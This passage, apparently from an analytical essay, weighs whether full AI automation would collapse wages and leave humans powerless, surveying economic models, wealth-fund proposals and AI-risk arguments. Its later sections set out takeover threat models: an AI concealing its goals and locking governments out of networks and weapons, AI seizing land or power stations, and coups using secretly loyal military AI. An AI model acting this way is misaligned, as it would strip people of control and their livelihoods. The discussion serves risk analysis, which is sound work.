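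Imas describes a better outcome, in which AI turns out like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to users rather than power companies. This could happen if free, downloadable models stayed only months behind the best ones, so that a firm in Lagos could use nearly the same AI as a firm in San Francisco. The Lagos firm would still need chips and power to run the AI, and those might be the expensive part.

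Charity could also help more than people might expect. Rich countries gave about $200 billion in foreign aid in 2024. If their economies grew tenfold and they kept giving the same share, they would give $2 trillion a year, which would be $2,000 for each of the poorest billion people if it all went to them. However, several of these countries have cut their aid since 2024.

### Sharing out the machines

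How a government should share the gains depends on which part of the AI economy would earn the money. Growiec and colleagues divide production into thinking, which people or AI can do, and physical capital, such as robots and computer chips, which carries out the instructions. Neither is much use without the other. They write output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital and G combines human thinking (H) with AI.

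After full automation, production no longer needs human work. AI software can be copied onto every available chip and robot, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. In this model, income goes to whatever is scarce, so the share going to owners of physical capital rises towards 100 per cent, and the shares for human work and AI software fall towards zero.

This weakens the case for a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models, named after the small pieces of text AI companies bill for. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality at first, possibly by more than a tax on capital would. In the long run, though, it would tax a part of the economy that earned almost nothing. A tax on capital, including chips and robots, would keep working.

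Suppose Ann's machines earn $90,000 a year and Ben's earn $10,000. A 50 per cent tax, shared equally, would leave Ann with $70,000 and Ben with $30,000. The government could produce the same incomes by giving Ben some of Ann's machines, a policy that economists call universal basic capital. Under the tax, however, Ann keeps her machines and has an incentive to hide profits or to lobby for Ben's payment to grow more slowly than her income. If Ben holds his own share, his income grows when the machines earn more. Growiec and colleagues would forbid him to sell it, because otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated again.

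Imas has a similar worry about basic income, a regular payment to everyone. People who depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power, which he considers really dangerous once they can no longer earn a living. He also doubts basic capital, because nobody knows which companies' shares to hand out. Anthropic might fail and an obscure robotics firm might take its place. Trammell proposes raising money through a broad tax and using it to buy shares for everyone. Whether people's claims to income or shares would hold against much more capable machines is a separate question.

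In 2026 ideas of this kind moved from economics papers into politics. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. The fund would pay out 5 per cent a year, or just over $1,000 to each person. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans say AI firms should hand over half their stock.

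At the same 5 per cent, a fund would need about $800 trillion to pay every American adult the $150,000 that Barnett and colleagues describe, rather than $1,000. American households own roughly $180 trillion today. Even if they became ten times as rich, the fund would have to hold nearly half of their wealth.

AI companies have also proposed ways to share the gains. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes, among other early ideas, what The Decoder describes as a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI also warns there that the gains could end up in a few firms like itself. Anthropic has promised 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, if its stockholders agree, and counts about 20 per cent of its shares as dedicated to the public good, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are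 sketching plans* (2026). It has not decided who would benefit. At the company's valuation of close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, a 5 per cent annual payout on that 20 per cent would come to about $30 for each American, or little more than a dollar for each person on Earth. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public funds as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

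Governments have gone no further than the companies. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support government ownership of stock in AI companies, but a commentator in Fortune (2026) found no rule that would direct the income to people harmed by AI. Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study a fund for Malaysians, but *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (Lowyat.NET) does not say who would pay for it or who would qualify.

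All these plans assume that the owners are people, or companies that belong to people. Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems keep what they earn and buy machines of their own. To a country's citizens this would look the same as foreign ownership, because the money would go to somebody else. People might keep their property and even become more equal, but their share of the economy would shrink towards zero. People and AI systems might then compete for land, energy and minerals, and a capable enough AI could ignore human property rights. The economists write that their "own humble redistribution policies" would become irrelevant at that point, and their comparison of the policies assumes that it never comes.

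## The case that people would still have paid work

Public funds and basic incomes would matter much less if people could keep earning a living. Noah Smith, an economics writer, accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but he still expects plentiful, well-paid jobs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes his claim to dispute it. Some optimists rely on a two-hundred-year-old theorem about trade, and others on the fact that customers want a person to provide some things. If they are right, the six-step argument for the short path fails at step 4, because people would earn more than it costs to support them.

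### A theorem about trade

A person has a comparative advantage in making something if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. David Ricardo first stated the idea formally in 1817, according to Econlib. He showed that two parties can both gain by specialising and trading, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or cook 4 meals. The AI is 100 times as fast as the person at reports but only 25 times as fast at meals, so the person should cook. An hour of human cooking saves the AI 2.4 minutes, which is enough time for it to write 4 reports, while the person could have written only 1 in that hour.

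The person's wage depends on how scarce AI labour is, so the theorem alone doesn't determine it. Nobody will pay more for the 4 meals the person cooks in an hour than they would cost from the AI. If an hour of AI costs $0.10, the AI can cook a meal for a tenth of a cent, and the person can earn at most $0.004 an hour. If AI is so scarce that an hour costs $1,000, a meal from the AI costs $10, and the person can earn up to $40 an hour. The person cooks at the same speed in both cases, and Ricardo's theorem holds in both.

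An hour of AI work could cost $1,000 if each of those 100 reports were worth $10 to somebody. But that price would give investors a strong reason to build more chips and power stations, so it would last only if uses for AI grew as fast as the supply of computing power. They can keep up for a while. In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel points out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though the world had far more computing power. Over a longer period, though, the price of computing has fallen enormously.

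The theorem also leaves out the effort of working together. Patel expects companies to organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. If the AI in the example had to spend 3 minutes an hour instructing and checking the cook, it would lose more time than the cook saved, so it would do better without the cook even if the cook worked for free.

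### Wages that depend on the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if computers could do any work given enough computing power. He is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council. He assumes the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit, and that replacing any given worker takes a finite amount of it.

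Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science, making decisions, policing and national security. Supplementary work can stay at its present scale without limiting growth, and he suggests that it includes crafts, literature, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics. He concludes that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though some people may work alongside them, and that people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

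Ricardo's theorem does not rule out people losing all paid work. They could specialise in growing food while machines did everything else, but the machines' output would keep growing while the food supply did not. Sooner or later it would be profitable to move some computing power into farming.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in Restrepo's model eventually becomes Y = A × (Q + H), where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output per unit of computing. Before full automation, more machines make people's work more valuable because people and machines multiply each other's output, but not afterwards, when their contributions are simply added together.

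A worker then earns A times the computing needed to replace them. Suppose replacing a plumber for an hour takes 1,000 units of computing, each of which would produce 3 cents' worth of goods elsewhere. Employing the plumber saves $30, so the plumber can earn $30. A potter doing supplementary work would earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace her, because otherwise somebody would automate pottery. Neither wage grows as fast as the economy. If engineers halved the computing needed for plumbing and nothing else changed, the plumber's wage would halve.

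The labour share in this economy is at most H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. The fall could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, eight billion people would still have at least 80,000 times the computing power of those computers. But he also cites an estimate that computing could reach 10^54 operations per second in the long run, which would reduce people's share to less than a trillionth of a trillionth.

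Restrepo's most hopeful result is that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went on producing as people do now, they would make as much as before. So if the economy outside uses its workers efficiently, it must get at least that much from them. This holds for workers as a group, but an individual plumber or translator could still lose badly. It also assumes that computing and labour are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would need fields and fuel, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that people own the land too, so their wages and rents together would still rise. That would do little for people who own no land, such as tenant farmers.

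### Wages that rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the years before full automation. It breaks all work into tiny tasks, ranks them by how much computing each needs, and has machines take over more of them every year. The economy needs every task, and the tasks depend on one another. Automation therefore raises wages at first, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Later it lowers wages, because too many people crowd into too few tasks.

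A simple example has eleven equally important tasks, ten units of machinery and one unit of labour. When machines can do five of the tasks, each of those gets two units of machinery, and the other six share the one unit of labour. Labour is scarce, so employers pay well for it. When machines can do ten tasks, each of those gets one unit of machinery, and the last task gets the whole unit of labour. Labour is then no scarcer than machinery and earns no more. In Korinek and Suh's calculation for an economy with these proportions, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of the tasks. From about 83 per cent, wages fall steeply, by around 85 per cent.

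People would still be doing about a sixth of the tasks when that fall began. Wages could therefore collapse well before the last human job disappeared, even though the economy would still stop if everyone went on strike. Being needed in this way would not protect workers' pay, despite Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you're needed. So many people would be available for the remaining tasks that any one worker could easily be replaced by another.

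How far wages fall depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, since new factories and equipment make the remaining workers more valuable. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes 5 years, they collapse after about 3. If AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones, wages crash and then start to recover around year 9, once investment has caught up. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human work can get and enough of it is very complex. However, the human brain's finite computing power is a reason to think there is a limit.

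Korinek and Suh also model a deliberate slowdown of automation. In the 20-year version, a government that wanted the highest possible wages would start slowing automation in about year 14. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the country would eventually give up almost everything it could have produced. It would also have to keep the policy in place while other countries did not.

Two additions to the model push wages in opposite directions. If AI automates research as well, technology improves so fast that wages recover and then rise rapidly. But if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, wages peak and then decline even when automation proceeds at its traditional pace. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two additions in one model, so their work does not show which effect would be stronger.

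### A fixed supply of land

Barnett thinks scarce resources will eventually push wages down. In his Epoch AI essay, he extends the formula for output to Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where W is land, or anything else essential that investment can't create, and the exponents add up to 1. AI workers still count as labour, and the wage becomes a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c.

If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c), where c is the share of income that goes to landowners. If that share is 0.1, the wage falls by about 21 per cent when labour and capital grow tenfold, by half when they grow a thousandfold, and to a quarter of its original level when they grow a millionfold. If the share is 0.3, thousandfold growth cuts the wage to an eighth.

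Better technology could cancel these losses. A would only have to rise fourfold to make up for the millionfold increase in the first example, and AI researchers might manage that quickly. Even without that, a quarter of today's American wage would be enough to survive on at today's prices, but rents in the same example would rise about 250,000-fold, and food grown on land would become much more expensive.

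Barnett's pessimism is therefore about the period after technology runs into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth has to slow at some point, and the economy would then resemble the one before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept pushing wages back towards subsistence because farmland was limited.

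Wages could also fall sooner if AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they need. The world's supply of computing doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. When the number of workers grows much faster than equipment such as railways, each worker adds less to output.

Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. These odds don't come from the formula. They depend on how long innovation stays ahead of scarcity, which nobody knows. They already account for customers who prefer people and for laws that protect human workers, so an optimist who raises those points adds nothing new.

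Barnett replies to the argument from comparative advantage that the theorem is compatible with any wage, however low, and that anyone can find work by agreeing to do it for almost nothing.

### Why wages might rise anyway

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell argues that people on both sides overlook their own assumptions. Almost any economic model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce the labour share. Total wages are output multiplied by the labour share, so they could rise or fall.

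Trammell illustrates this with simple formulas in which K is machinery and L is human work. In the table, each formula starts with one unit of machinery and one of human work, and machinery then rises to 10,000 units.

| How people and machines combine | Wage at the start | Wage at the end | Labour share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do everything, but people still add something extra: (√K + √L)² | 2 | 101 | 1% |
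| People and machines are interchangeable: K + L | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| They are interchangeable and compete for limited resources: √(K + L) | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.005% |

Workers' share of income falls almost to zero in all three rows, but the wage rises fiftyfold in the top row, stays the same in the middle row and falls by nearly 99 per cent in the bottom row. Restrepo's economy resembles the middle row, and Barnett's long run resembles the bottom row.

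Trammell disputes the common argument that nobody will hire people at a decent wage if a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He says a kilowatt-hour might then produce so much that power companies could charge a lot for it, as in the example of the AI hour that costs $1,000. He compares the arrival of robots to population growth, which doesn't have to lower anyone's wage if investment keeps up and there is enough land for everybody.

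Barnett commented under the post that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, and much of their disagreement is about how far the economy will grow. Trammell considers the drag from natural resources weak, because only a small part of income now goes to their owners. He says this holds as long as the economy is not too far from where it is today, but an economy with a million times as many workers would be very far from that.

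Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall without any shortage of land. Suppose a haulage company can spend its money on driverless lorries or on better lorries for its human drivers. As driverless lorries improve, they earn a higher return, and the company stops buying lorries for its drivers. The drivers' wages fall because they have worse equipment, and if machines become productive enough on their own, wages fall towards zero. Wages would stay steady only if the tools that help people kept improving too, though they could improve more slowly than the machines that replace people.

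Trammell's criticism of Korinek and Suh is more technical. After the collapse in their model, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of machinery, and they calculate that amount. He objects that the answer depends on which features of today's economy they hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes for people. An equally reasonable choice could give a completely different wage. Crowding could still make labour less scarce, but the 85 per cent fall is not a reliable forecast.

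### Work that people want from a person

All these models assume that a meal is worth the same whether a person or a machine cooks it. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that this assumption leaves out a large and growing part of the economy. He calls it the relational sector, meaning goods and services that are worth more because a person provides them. His first example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

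Imas points to farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts to people wanting different things as they get richer, and the rest to changes in prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas expects that if AI made everyone richer, more spending would go to teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople.

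His experiments suggest a reason. In one, people bid for art prints described as made by a person or with AI. Being the only copy raised the value of the human-made print by 44 per cent and the AI-made one by 21 per cent. Imas thinks people see anything made by AI as easy to copy, even when told only one exists. This is useful evidence about art prints, but it doesn't show what patients would pay for a human nurse if a machine were much better at nursing. Imas complains that economists lack such data for most jobs.

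Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a large enough gap in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks who would insist on seeing a person instead. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic", and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But it might become hard to defend human judges if machines were clearly fairer, or to tell a robot priest from a human one.

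Trammell objects that new products could draw spending away from human services. In the interview with Patel, he imagines a Mongolian in the distant past trying to predict how people would spend their money once they were rich. If they could buy only horses, yurts and yogurt, they would soon have enough of all three and might spend the rest on singers. People are now vastly richer, yet they spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors keep giving them other things to buy. AI could produce new goods faster than ever. Imas replies that he accepts the labour share may fall, and argues only that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies.

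Saving could also shrink that part. Some people eventually have all the machine-made goods they want and spend the rest of their money on human company, while others always want more data centres or rockets. Trammell points out that the second group would save more and end up owning most of the wealth. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial-arts instructors but keeps most of his fortune in Meta. This kind of spending can give one instructor a good living, but it couldn't do the same for a billion people if most of the world's money went into more machines.

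Imas concedes that he has no reason to expect AI systems with wishes of their own to prefer dealing with people. His case therefore depends on humans owning the machines. When a barista buys a machine-made coat, the money goes to whoever owns the factory. A human owner might spend some of it on coffee served by a person, but an AI owner probably wouldn't. People in the relational sector would then keep buying from AI owners without selling them anything, and would gradually run out of money.

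Even if Imas is entirely right, the jobs he describes could remain when machines can physically do all the work, because customers would prefer a person. His argument is a good reason to expect people to earn wages after full automation, but it does not show that anyone would still depend on those workers.

### Horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of workers with the recent fate of horses. Most economists now reject the comparison, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows that horses had a long run of good luck before their decline, much as human workers have had. A horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, and some observers expected canals to put horses out of work, but demand for transport grew instead. Railways cut the number of stagecoaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day to one within three years, but horses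 were needed to cart the new rail freight to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Then engines became good enough to replace horses almost everywhere. By 1960 the American horse population had fallen by 85 per cent, even though horses had a comparative advantage throughout. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing, because each acre it ploughs means giving up 5 ton-miles of its own hauling but frees the tractor to haul 10. But if those 10 ton-miles bring in $2 and the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Cheaper goods did not save horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but stabling, vets and the farmer's time still cost money. *Why comparative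 advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage does not guarantee that horses will be kept out of the glue factory.

The comparison with horses has obvious weaknesses. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, responds to readers who raised it against his claim that AGI would not make human labour worthless. He argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, while AI and people have different strengths. He adds that people can learn to use new technology, and that they own the machines and will spend the proceeds on one another. The first reply assumes that AI will keep some weakness that matters, which full automation rules out by definition. The reply about ownership is better, because horses never owned the machines that replaced them.

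Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that when AI makes something cheaper, customers spend what they save on something else, which may require human work. He notes that the American industries that buy the most software pay 67 per cent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 per cent in those that buy the least. He says human work would disappear only if every dollar anyone spends went through a supply chain with no people in it.

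Albrecht's standard for obsolescence, that demand falls to zero, is very strict. Even horses don't meet it, since about 3 million horses and mules remained on American farms in 1960 and horses still work at racetracks. Workers could be very badly off long before demand for them reached zero.

Albrecht also calculates a minimum labour share. If 15 per cent of spending still went on things like elder care and live performance, and 30 per cent of that paid for human work, people would earn at least 4.5 per cent of all income. He chose both percentages for illustration. Today, 4.5 per cent of American GDP shared among about 170 million workers would be roughly $8,000 each per year. If GDP grew tenfold, it would be $80,000. Even a tiny labour share could therefore support a comfortable life if the economy grew enough and prices didn't rise to match.

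### Paid, but not needed

A positive wage may still be too low to live on. Suppose the cook in the first example works 10 hours a day and needs $20 a day for food and shelter. She has to earn $2 an hour, which she can do only if an hour of AI costs at least $50. Below that price, she would still have a job and a comparative advantage in cooking, but she would need other income to survive.

Good wages would not give people power either. Restrepo ends his paper by observing that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, whereas in an AGI economy "we would not be missed". The work he expects machines to take over includes policing, national security and decision-making, which let people steer a country or refuse to cooperate with its rulers. People would be left with jobs in hotels, theatres and craft workshops, where even well-paid workers would put little pressure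 on a government by striking.

Restrepo lists judicial work among the jobs people might keep, and human judges could matter a great deal. But judges need somebody to carry out their rulings. Trammell also expects the rules that reserve such jobs for people to be temporary. He thinks a political system run by AI would probably outcompete the others if it were much more efficient.

All of these models, including the pessimistic ones, assume that machines and their owners will trade with people rather than take what they have. Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's law did not make it profitable for Europeans to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the labour of the people living on it.

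## The case that unemployment is not what causes the danger

Some AI-risk researchers are as worried as Grace and Critch but don't think unemployment is the source of the danger. They argue that AI systems might go to war for the land and energy that people own, and that unemployment would not be the cause. Other researchers reply that people have been safe so far largely because others needed their work. The two groups could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether saving jobs would help.

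### Protection from being needed

Being needed for work might keep people alive without keeping them in charge, as with slaves and serfs. The argument that unemployment would cause the danger starts from how societies treat people now. They reward people who produce something of value, do little for beggars and lock up thieves, so they seem to care more about productive people than about people in general. Full automation would make nearly everyone unproductive, and institutions would lose a practical reason to put human welfare first. AI systems would also lose a reason to spare people. While people could still compete at most tasks, even an AI that cared nothing for them would gain more by trading with them or enslaving them than by killing them.

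Some evidence for this comes from human conflicts. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, predict that mass killings are most likely where a country earns a lot from natural resources, its people are polarised, its institutions limit how that income can be shared, and labour is unproductive. Killing people leaves fewer claimants to the income, and the killers lose little if the victims' work was worth little. Data on countries and ethnic groups support the model. Full automation would create something like two of these conditions everywhere, since most income would come from property and little from human work. However, the model is about groups that already have something to fight over, and low-value labour makes their fight deadlier rather than starting it.

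*Position* compares a state funded by AI taxes to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are funded largely by oil, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most citizens there, as in Qatar, live fairly well but have little say over the monarchy.

### A fight over property

Critics of the causal argument start from comparative advantage, which implies that being worse than a machine at everything does not by itself put anyone out of work. They add that being out of work does not by itself hurt anyone, since many retired people live well without a job. Someone who owned land could still grow food on it, or have a cheap robot do so. As long as everyone respected property, humanity as a whole could live on what its own land and resources produced, however far wages fell. For everyone to die, somebody would have to take those resources.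 The critics think it is strange to call that unemployment, because most wars and revolutions could be described the same way, given that enemies who were content to trade would not need to fight.

This reasoning does not apply to people who own nothing. The critics accept that millions of them could starve, and say only that this would be a different catastrophe from extinction, in which the landowners would die too.

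A better reply from defenders of the causal argument is that property rights need enforcement. Once machines had replaced police officers and soldiers, owners would be safe only if the machines were loyal. Losing those jobs would therefore help cause the seizure that the critics fear.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) combines the two views in a simple game. If people and AI systems leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 points instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to punish the winner for breaking it.

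Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then supply a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. Each trade is worth only 3 points to each side, but they can repeat it, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

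Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade counted for 0.06 per cent less than the one before, the total from trading would never exceed 5,000 points. With one trade a week, that is a discount of about 3 per cent a year. The points are only illustrative, but peace in this game clearly requires a lot of patience.

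Peace also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein write that if people have nothing to offer, an AI's best strategy is once again to seize what they own. People could sell their land and minerals, but only once. Their work might keep its value if the AI were short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. If it were short of energy, it would have a strong incentive to take over the power stations and let people starve. In this model, clashing goals cause the conflict, and useful human work can prevent it.

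An example shows how both sides of the dispute could be right. Suppose a thousand people live in a valley. Their work is worth $30 million a year to an AI after wages, but the valley would be worth $50 million a year to it as a solar farm. Driving the people out would gain the AI $20 million a year. If it looked ten years ahead, it would do this whenever the fight cost less than $200 million. If their work became worthless, that limit would rise to $500 million.

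Unemployment would therefore determine whether the AI attacked if the fight cost $300 million. At $100 million the AI would attack even if everyone had a job, and at $600 million it would leave people alone even if nobody did. A more capable AI could probably win more cheaply, so having a job would protect people less as AI improved. An AI that cared about the people in the valley would not make this calculation.

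### Four combinations

Grace accepts that unemployment and extinction could each happen without the other. Full unemployment and loss of control can likewise combine in four ways.

Suppose people lose both their jobs and their control. Their government is funded by taxes on AI companies and no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of the damage to begin before the jobs disappear, because people stop learning skills that machines will soon take over. For example, if students expect AI to run air traffic control, few of them will train for it. If voters later want people back in the control towers, too few will know how to do the work. In this case, job loss has helped to cause the loss of control, because a country that had kept those skills could have changed course.

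People could also lose control while they still have jobs. Suppose robots are still clumsy, most people work as nurses, cooks and electricians, and unemployment is 5 per cent. An AI that does research for a drug company has been hiding its real goals, and it locks all governments out of their networks and weapons. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky finds it odd to expect AI to outdo low-skilled workers decades before high-skilled ones, and suspects that people who expect this are assuming that what is hard for humans will also be hard for AI.

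Humans could also lose control more slowly, without any AI having hidden goals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes armies and companies handing decisions to AI one after another to save money or time, until nobody can switch it off without wrecking the economy. Most people could stay employed throughout. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that pay and working conditions could get worse even if nearly everyone still had a job.

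In a happier scenario, people lose all their jobs but keep control because AI reliably cares about what they want. Thirty years after the last necessary job disappears, voters in one region choose a lake over a data centre, and the machines dismantle the data centre and fill the lake. In a companion post to her main essay, Grace writes that a large new supply of cheap thinking would on its own be "actively great", and that sharing it out unequally would be bad but not fatal. She fears instead that most of it will belong to new agents whose values don't suit a long human future.

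Finally, people might keep both their jobs and their control over AI. Suppose governments respond to a serious accident by limiting how capable AI can become. Doctors and programmers go on using AI much as they do now, and people stay in charge. The same policy protects jobs and human control, as one would expect if very capable AI is what threatens both.

If these stories are plausible, full unemployment is neither necessary nor sufficient for losing control. It could still be a cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. A more useful test is to suppose that AI is equally capable but the law guarantees everyone a job. The drug company's AI would be just as dangerous, but the country with the empty control towers would be safer, as long as the guaranteed jobs kept people practiced in the necessary skills.

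### When a few people keep control

Obedient AI complicates the dispute, because almost everyone could lose power to a few owners while humanity kept control.

Powerful people have always needed many helpers. In *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar writes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and she expects AI to make such workforces unnecessary. She imagines a company, Apex AI, that automates AI research in 2029. The US government puts all American AI development under a nine-member council, on which Apex gets three seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. By 2035 the economy has tripled, and the executives of Apex and another company control the council through the AI that drafts its proposals and filters its information. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggested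 that voters might happily accept such an arrangement because they were getting rich.

Machines still obey people in this scenario, but job loss helps take power away from most people, who can no longer strike or rebel effectively. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if labour earned only a small share of income, people could no longer regain influence through hard work. Countries that fell behind could also struggle to regain influence. Suppose one country is a year behind another on the same growth path. If both grow by 10 per cent a year, the leader's economy stays 10 per cent larger. If growth speeds up to 100 per cent a year, the same one-year lead makes it twice as large.

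The danger may depend mostly on a small number of jobs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them, or that the heads of AI projects could build secret loyalties into military robots. One person might then seize power, even in an established democracy. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, less than 1 per cent of its workforce. Replacing all of them would hardly affect the unemployment rate, but it would remove the people who might refuse to carry out a coup.

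Power could also become concentrated in an economy with plenty of jobs. Noah Smith expects such an economy, but he still worries about rule by "Robot Lords" in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*. He wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be pulling ahead of their rivals, though he was unsure how well they could defend their lead.

Many researchers treat rule by a few as a separate problem from AI escaping human control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, puts the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits in a category of their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that power can become concentrated while AI does exactly what its operators intend. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the team's guesses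 range from 2 to 20 per cent for the chance that a company head uses AI to become a dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suspects that a human ruler would be worse than an AI one, partly because he expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

Others doubt that any group could keep control for long. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise it, and that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Someone planning a coup would have to trust machines to seize power for him, and once he had replaced the people who might resist, he would have nobody left to check the machines. Hadshar notes that fear of this might deter some plotters. If a plotter went ahead and the AI had goals of its own, his coup would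 become the first stage of an AI takeover.

AI might instead make dictatorships last much longer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Hadshar thinks machines could enforce a dictator's values permanently, even after the dictator dies. No living person could then change the dictator's decisions, and humanity would have lost control to machines that were still perfectly obedient.

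### What saving jobs could achieve

If unemployment is only a symptom, keeping people at work would not reduce the danger. Only limits on AI or better-aligned AI would help. Keeping everyone employed might even hide the danger, because a country would lose one of its clearest signs that machines had overtaken people.

If unemployment is a cause, aligning each AI system may not be enough. A government could use AI that followed every instruction and still neglect citizens it no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues make this point and add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Protecting jobs might help, but in this argument the danger comes from people no longer being needed, and a law can keep people in paid work that nobody needs. To keep people needed, governments would have to limit AI by stopping machines from doing some of the work.

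People who disagree about what causes the danger can therefore support some of the same limits. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. Such a ban could keep many people's work necessary and prevent the most dangerous systems from being built. It would do less to stop a few people from misusing AI that already exists. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa worry that decisions about AI are already moving beyond democratic control.

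## How long the path would be

Governments would need time to agree on such limits. How much they have depends on when AI takes the last human job and how soon afterwards people would lose control. The short-path argument is only about the period after the last job, so a forecast that AI will take every job by 2035 does not support it unless people would lose control soon after.

People could also lose control before the last job is gone. Critch forecasts that most of the danger will come before 2040. If people lost control by then and roofers still had work in 2060, control would have ended at least twenty years before the last job did.

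### Losing control first

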